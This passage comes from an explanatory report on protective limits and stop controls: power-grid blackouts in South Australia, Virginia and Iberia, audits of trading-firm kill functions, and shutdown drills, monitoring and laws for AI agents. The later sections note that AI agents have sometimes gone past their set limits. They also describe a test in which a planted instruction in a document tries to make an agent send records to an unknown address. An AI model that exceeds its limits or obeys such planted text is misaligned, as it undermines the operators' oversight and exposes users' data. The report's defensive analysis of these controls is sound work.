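**Fall per second = normal frequency × shortage ÷ (2 × stored energy)**

South Australia's gas-fired generators stored about 3,000 megawatt-seconds. With a shortage of 1,000 MW, the formula gives a fall of 50 × 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 8.3 Hz a second. At that rate, the frequency takes 0.24 seconds to fall from 49 Hz, where load shedding begins, to 47 Hz, where generators may disconnect. The relays and circuit breakers needed between 0.15 and 0.25 seconds to act at each stage, so most of the stages could not finish in time.

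In Britain, the frequency took more than a minute to fall to the level that triggers the first stage of load shedding. The difference came mainly from the size of the grid, because a large grid has far more spinning machines to slow the fall.

Faster relays alone might not have prevented the South Australian blackout. Even if load shedding had cut off 60% of demand in time, AEMO estimates that about 800 MW of demand would have remained, which may still have been too much for the generators still running in the state.

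#### Changing the settings

The dip budgets were meant to protect the turbines. Repeated dips stress the tower and machinery, and they heat components that need time to cool. But the owners told AEMO that they could allow more dips without harming the turbines, so the original settings had been more cautious than the equipment required. AGL, which owned some of the affected farms, replied that its turbines had performed as designed and in line with the standards in force. AEMO agreed that the standards set no specific minimum that would have prevented the loss of power.

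The budgets had not shown up in simulations because the wind farms' computer models did not include them. They had not shown up in ordinary records either, because a turbine with a budget of two dips behaves normally when there are only one or two. To find such a limit, an operator has to ask the owner or test a sequence of dips.

AEMO restricted the affected farms' output until their owners had raised the settings. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults occurred within two seconds, and all the farms in the first group that were running stayed connected. AEMO thought the old settings would probably have disconnected some or all of those turbines. This is unusually good evidence that changing a limit helped, because much the same hazard recurred.

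Some risk remained because the farms limited to ten dips had the same limit over 30 minutes, and the state's transmission network had once recorded 11 faults in 30 minutes. Not every fault would activate every turbine's ride-through mode, so these farms were unlikely to all reach the limit together.

AEMO also restricted the flow on the connection to Victoria so that losing the connection would not by itself make the frequency fall faster than 3 Hz a second. With the same stored energy as on the day of the blackout, the formula gives a maximum shortage of 360 MW. At 3 Hz a second, the frequency would take about 0.67 seconds to fall from 49 to 47 Hz, which gives load shedding time to act.

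South Australia later added a remedial action scheme for sudden surges on its connection to Victoria. The scheme first draws extra power from batteries, then sheds load, and separates the two states only as a last step. In 2016, the state separated before any load was shed, because frequency stayed above 49 Hz until the connection was lost.

### Virginia, 2024: three dips in a minute

A similar budget caused a sudden loss of demand in the United States on 10 July 2024, after a piece of lightning-protection equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the event without naming the place, but Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, places it in Northern Virginia, which has a high concentration of data centres.

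Automatic reclosing tried several times to reconnect the line from each end. The fault was permanent, so the attempts caused five more dips after the first, all within 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the relays cleared each one properly.

Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over at once when the voltage dips. Some systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Many of these data centres also counted the dips, and three within a minute typically moved the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this rule "3 strikes you're out".

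About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid. Of this, 1,260 MW left at the third dip and did not return for hours. With less demand, the frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 Hz. The local voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports it. Nobody else lost power, and NERC found no serious threat to the grid.

A data centre's owner has good reason to count voltage dips, because several in a row may mean that the grid supply is about to fail, and batteries can carry the load for only a short time. Switching to generators early protects the computers. The harm comes from many sites using the same rule, because the same dips can then make them all disconnect from the grid at once.

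The reclosing sequence and the counting rule were each reasonable, but nobody had coordinated them. According to NERC's timings, the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. If the later reclosing attempts had all started 45 seconds later, no single minute would have contained three dips. The margin would have been less than half a second, though, so changing the counting rule would be more reliable. A longer pause would also keep the line out of service longer after a fault that had already cleared.

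### The repeat in 2026 and the new rules

On 22 July 2026, a line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, again sent data centres to backup power. Henry puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) gives 3,800 MW and reports that the event was the largest of its kind for PJM, the region's grid operator. The loss was at least twice as large as the one in 2024.

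POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by the Amazon data-centre engineer Shalin Savalia, reports that PJM recorded a change in frequency but no effect on the reliability of the main grid. Savalia compares the data centres to thousands of uncoordinated protective devices. Designers copied the same plans from site to site, so the sites now disconnect together. He recommends abandoning the counting rules that keep a site off the grid for hours, and asks grid companies to publish their reclosing sequences so data centres can plan for them.

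Savalia's employer has an interest in how regulators write these rules, but he acknowledges that riding through a disturbance lets it travel further into the building, and that some existing equipment cannot do so. A data centre that reconnects also needs a limit on how quickly its demand returns. If 3,000 MW of demand came back at once, supply would suddenly fall short because generators had just reduced their output. Restoring it over 30 minutes would add 100 MW a minute, which operators could plan for.

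Regulators had begun to act before the July event:

- **May:** An alert from NERC (2026) called for immediate changes to how grid companies model, monitor, test and protect large computing sites.
- **July:** The US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file reliability standards for such sites by 31 December. NERC (2026) describes ride-through as a high priority for FERC and its own board.
- **August:** Ride-through requirements took effect in Texas, according to Savalia.
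- **October:** NERC's proposed standards passed their final industry ballot, as Patel reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026).
- **November:** NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM's filings included ride-through rules meant to prevent a repeat of July.

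NERC's draft criteria would cover sites with a connection of at least 20 MW at 60 kilovolts or more, if they include at least 1 MW of computing. This includes sites much smaller than the largest data centres. A low threshold makes sense when many sites use the same protective setting, because 100 sites of 30 MW can drop as much demand as one site of 3,000 MW.

When a site's settings are uncertain, Texas planners already make the cautious assumption in their simulations that it disconnects whenever the voltage stays below 75% of normal for at least 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. Every dip in the 2024 event would have met that condition. Owners who can document better ride-through get a more favourable model, which gives them a reason to disclose their settings. South Australia's grid operator lacked such information in 2016.

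### Spain and Portugal, 2025: shedding load when voltage is too high

Load shedding helps when generation falls short, but it can make high voltage worse. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, describes this as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the final report of a 49-member expert panel, which found many interacting causes.

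Power plants can lower the voltage by absorbing *reactive power*, which supports the electric and magnetic fields in equipment without delivering energy to customers. Spain had long required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but did not use that ability. According to EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, most of these plants ran at a fixed *power factor*, which kept their reactive power in proportion to their output.

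Suppose a solar farm absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW. If it cuts production to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises even if it is already high. The controller is following its setting, which does not take account of the voltage. The panel lists rapid reductions in output among the causes of the blackout.

In the half-hour before the blackout, power on the grid swung back and forth in two periods of *oscillation*. Operators took steps to calm it, but PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that these steps also raised the voltage. This left the grid with less margin against over-voltage.

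That margin was small to begin with. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts in normal operation. Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, explains that generators could already switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts. This was at most 5 kilovolts, or about 1%, above the highest permitted voltage.

#### What disconnected

In ENTSO-E's account, the final sequence began at 12:32:57, when 355 MW of generation, including wind and solar, disconnected in Granada. Plants in other parts of Spain followed within seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and *r* in the branching model rose above 1.

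Small solar installations also contributed. Equipment makers gave the panel data showing that many *inverters*, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, had switched off because of high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* adds that this could happen even when the voltage on the main transmission grid was within its limits. An operator watching only the main grid could therefore miss the first disconnections. When rooftop panels switch off, the house draws more power from the grid, so their loss looks like an increase in demand.

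#### Why load shedding did not help

Once enough generation had disconnected, the frequency fell and relays in both countries began to cut off customers. By then, high voltage was already driving the cascade. Disconnecting customers raises the voltage further because it reduces the flow on the lines. The sudden loss of demand in Virginia had the same effect on a smaller scale.

For example, a grid that is 1,000 MW short might shed 1,000 MW of demand to restore the balance. If the resulting rise in voltage then disconnects another 1,200 MW of generation, the grid is 1,200 MW short. Shedding more demand would briefly correct the frequency but raise the voltage again. The load-shedding relays acted on frequency, as designed, but frequency was no longer a good guide to the right response.

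Load shedding may also have disconnected some of the generation it was meant to preserve. A relay that disconnects a neighbourhood also disconnects its rooftop solar panels. If a circuit has 10 MW of demand and 6 MW of solar generation, disconnecting it relieves the grid by only 4 MW.

The connections between Spain and France disconnected when the Iberian generators fell out of step with the rest of Europe, as the connection to Victoria had in 2016. This time, the separation protected the rest of Europe, which had no significant disturbance apart from a small area of France near the border.

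Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

#### How complete the account is

Experts from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout led the panel, which included regulators as well as grid companies. This makes its report more independent than most of the network companies' accounts of their own outages. But Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generating and local distribution companies, and that some data was still missing when the panel published its first report in October 2025. Without a plant's own records, investigators may be unable to tell whether the plant disconnected at its permitted setting or too early.

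The final report makes 17 recommendations, including better voltage control, clearer requirements for reactive power, and closer coordination between the main grid and local networks. According to EPRI's slides from June 2025, Spain's grid operator planned to start using renewable plants' voltage control in the last quarter of that year. This would let the plants respond to rising voltage before their relays disconnect them.

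Raising the disconnection settings would also widen the margin, but they can go no higher than the voltage the equipment can withstand. Lowering the highest voltage allowed in normal operation would widen it without that risk of damage, though operators would then need more equipment or more help from power plants to hold the voltage down. ENTSO-E says the solutions the panel recommends already exist, so the remaining work is mostly for operators, plant owners and regulators to agree on the settings.

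## Surveys, audits and stop drills: whether operators can use the limits they have

Incident reports mostly describe organisations whose limits failed. Supervisors and researchers also examine many organisations, including ones with no serious accidents, so their findings give a better idea of what is normal. But they usually work from documents, which can show that a company has a stop control without showing that it works.

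### What supervisors found at trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten large, medium-sized and small firms that trade with their own money, but does not explain how the regulator chose them. FCA staff read each firm's latest assessment of its own compliance with RTS 6 and the supporting evidence. They then requested more data on particular areas and met the firms.

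All ten firms had adequate controls for checking orders before sending them. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. This is encouraging, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all such firms had inadequate controls, ten firms chosen at random would all pass about 6% of the time.

The weaknesses were mostly in how firms managed their controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff poorly understood how the controls worked. Some firms' lists of trading algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one, so in an emergency, staff might have to find out whom to call. Some firms tested their algorithms against only a narrow range of market conditions, and those that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations.

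RTS 6 requires a kill function, and the FCA checked whether each firm had addressed every part of RTS 6. But its published findings do not mention kill functions or describe any exercise in which a firm had to cancel its open orders, so the review does not show whether the ten firms could have stopped a faulty program quickly. The FCA asked two firms for formal assurances of improvement, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), and had made no further data requests by September 2025.

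In the United States, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, publishes a yearly account of what its examiners find. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) covers weak limits on orders sent to exchanges, and several of the weaknesses resemble those at Knight and Citigroup:

| Weakness FINRA found | Similar case |
|---|---|
| Price checks that leave out some types of order | Knight's price collar did not cover orders for the opening auction |
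| Poor control over temporary changes to limits | Citigroup left a threshold at 15% for two years after raising it during the pandemic |
| Separate controls that the firm never considers together | Citigroup's London desk had hard blocks on single orders but none on a whole basket |
| Annual reviews with no record of what the firm examined | Knight's staff mostly listed existing controls without considering how SMARS might malfunction |

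Other firms therefore had the same faults as Knight and Citigroup. But FINRA selects its findings from examinations, market surveillance and enforcement cases, and it does not give the number of firms behind each one, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

FINRA also found firms that relied on an exchange's or supplier's controls without understanding how they worked. Some let the exchange set their limits. This weakens the protection of having two separate checks, because a mistake by the exchange would affect both.

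Some practices FINRA recommends would have helped in earlier cases. One is to choose substitute data in advance, such as the previous day's closing price, for use when current prices are missing. Citigroup's warning about the size of the whole basket failed because it lacked such data. FINRA also advises firms to check that a hard block takes effect when an order crosses its threshold. FINRA does not mention kill switches in its findings on market access, which cover Rule 15c3-5.

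### How many AI agents have a documented stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It includes chat assistants that can use other software, agents that operate a web browser, and tools for automating office work. It leaves out agents built for a single field, so it is only indirect evidence about software that manages routers or power lines.

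Developers of 20 of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four products run autonomously with no documented stop: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, operators can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. To stop one faulty agent among 50, an operator would have to stop the other 49 too, which is a strong reason to hesitate.

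Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The figure of 20 therefore counts documented stops. The number of agents that a user can reliably stop could be lower, because some documented stops might not work, or higher, because some agents might have stops that are not documented.

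Stopping an agent is also harder if nobody can see what it is doing. Twelve of the 30 products either offer no usage monitoring or only tell users when they have reached a usage limit. Public documents for many of the business products do not make clear whether a customer can monitor individual tasks.

IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* notes that AI agents have at times gone past the limits set for them. A stop control should therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. Revoking an agent's access to a router from outside is safer than asking the agent to stop.

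### What a stop drill has to test

An operator can find out more by stopping an agent on purpose. Tsipursky proposed such a drill for broadband companies in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, ahead of an industry conference on 1 December 2026. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated actions to carry out, including a message to a supplier and an account update that wait in a queue. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials stopped working, any tasks it had delegated were cancelled, and the logs recorded what happened.

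Closing an agent's program may not cancel the tasks it has queued or delegated. Suppose an operator stops an agent that was changing a setting on ten routers. The agent has already changed four, scheduled three for that night and passed three to a second agent with its own credentials.

| What the operator does | Changes that still go ahead |
|---|---|
| Closes the first agent's program | 6 |
| Also clears the queue | 3 |
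| Also cancels the second agent's task and credentials | 0 |

After the first step, a status screen could correctly show that the agent had stopped while six changes were still on their way, so Tsipursky does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof. He also wants every delegated task to inherit the original agent's limits, including when its credentials expire.

Even a successful stop leaves four routers with the new setting and six with the old one. Tsipursky's drill does not cover the risks of this mixed state, so an operator would also need to check that the network is safe in it or that engineers can quickly undo the four changes.

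Earlier outages suggest other conditions that drills should include. An outage can lock engineers out, as one did at Rogers, so drills should include sending the stop command over the backup connection while the main network is unavailable. At least some drills should run under heavy load. Repeating the same easy drill adds little because it leaves other uses of the control untested. Cloudflare's kill switch caused an outage the first time engineers used it on a new type of rule.

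Tsipursky recommends a separate test in which a document contains a hidden instruction, such as a false company policy that tells the agent to send records to an unfamiliar address. The agent should treat the text as information and not obey it. Unlike the shutdown drill, which tests whether the operator can take away the agent's authority, this tests whether the agent stays within it.

The proposal is an opinion column by a consultant and reports no drill results. Its useful part is the list of checks, most of which an operator could try on a test network without risk to customers. Tsipursky also suggests using an outside evaluator, because a supplier may report that everything is healthy when access has not ended.

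### Knowing what to stop

A kill switch is useful only after someone has noticed that something is wrong and worked out which controller is responsible. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raised this objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, after CrowdStrike, a larger security company, launched a product that stops AI agents, prevents them from restarting and cuts off their network access.

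Parnes works for a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the slow responses at Knight and Amazon support him. The number of harmful actions before a stop is roughly

**Actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to identify + minutes to stop)**

Suppose a faulty agent makes one change a minute. Staff need 40 minutes to notice, 15 to find the right agent and 5 to stop it, so the agent makes 60 changes before they stop it. A switch that works instantly would cut the total only to 55. Smith and Pai's default budget of five actions an hour would cut it to about 5, even if staff were just as slow.

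Automatic limits therefore cover much of the gap. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, supports this approach. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as those in a power station. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises operators to set safety thresholds and compare the AI's behaviour with readings from other sensors, so that a person has a chance to intervene.

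A budget for the number of commands helps less if a single command can do the damage. A cap of five commands an hour would not have stopped the command that disconnected Facebook's data centres. An automatic limit can act only on what it measures, and a fault can stop the measurements too, as happened at Google.

Operators can take steps to identify the right agent faster. CISA advises them to log each AI system under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Specialists interviewed by IT Brew recommend keeping an inventory of agents and giving each one only the permissions it needs for its task. One of them also suggests credentials that expire. If credentials last ten minutes and renewing them requires a fresh check, an agent that fails the check loses access within ten minutes, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

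Someone also needs the authority to use the stop switch. When a company buys software with an agent built in, it may be unclear whether the supplier or the company's own head of technology should decide to stop the agent, and stopping it may interrupt a service people depend on. A drill can expose this problem too, if the person on duty has to decide instead of following a script.

### What the law requires

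The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including AI used in critical infrastructure. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the new start date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Operators therefore have about a year before the oversight duty applies to them.

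The CISA guidance of December 2025 is advice. Its issuers include the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, and they think language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also warn that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by linking actions more tightly.

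They also want operators to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and to include ways of bypassing a failed AI system in their emergency plans. The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills, so an operator could have a working kill switch but nobody able to take over. A drill would reveal this only if staff ran the process by hand for a while after the AI stopped.

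The US bill would be binding but has not become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, would require certain AI companies to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the systems down. By default, it covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Most power and telephone companies would therefore have no duty under it. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

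The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after deciding that a serious incident has occurred, such as unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The Secretary would first have to consult two other senior officials. A shutdown order might prevent a second incident, but it would come far too late to contain a failure that spreads within minutes, like the one at Rogers. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

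A shutdown order could stop many controllers at once. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. If 500 routers have agents that use the same model, shutting it down would halt automatic repairs on all of them. Agents that followed Smith and Pai's rules would then only monitor, which is safe unless the network needs repairs at that moment. The bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the detailed rules, including whether to move operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

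A legal duty to have a stop control does not show that the control works. Knight was already legally required to block duplicate orders when its program sent millions of them. The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down, but not to practise doing so. The government would check compliance only after a company reported that it had carried out a shutdown order, so the control could be fully tested for the first time in a real emergency.

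Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a policy research group, makes a related criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to meet the government's standard and then stop improving, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". His prediction would be more persuasive if companies were already competing to prove that their stop controls work, but Staufer and colleagues found no public results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in their index. The bill would also have the government publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment, and these could include a regular drill.
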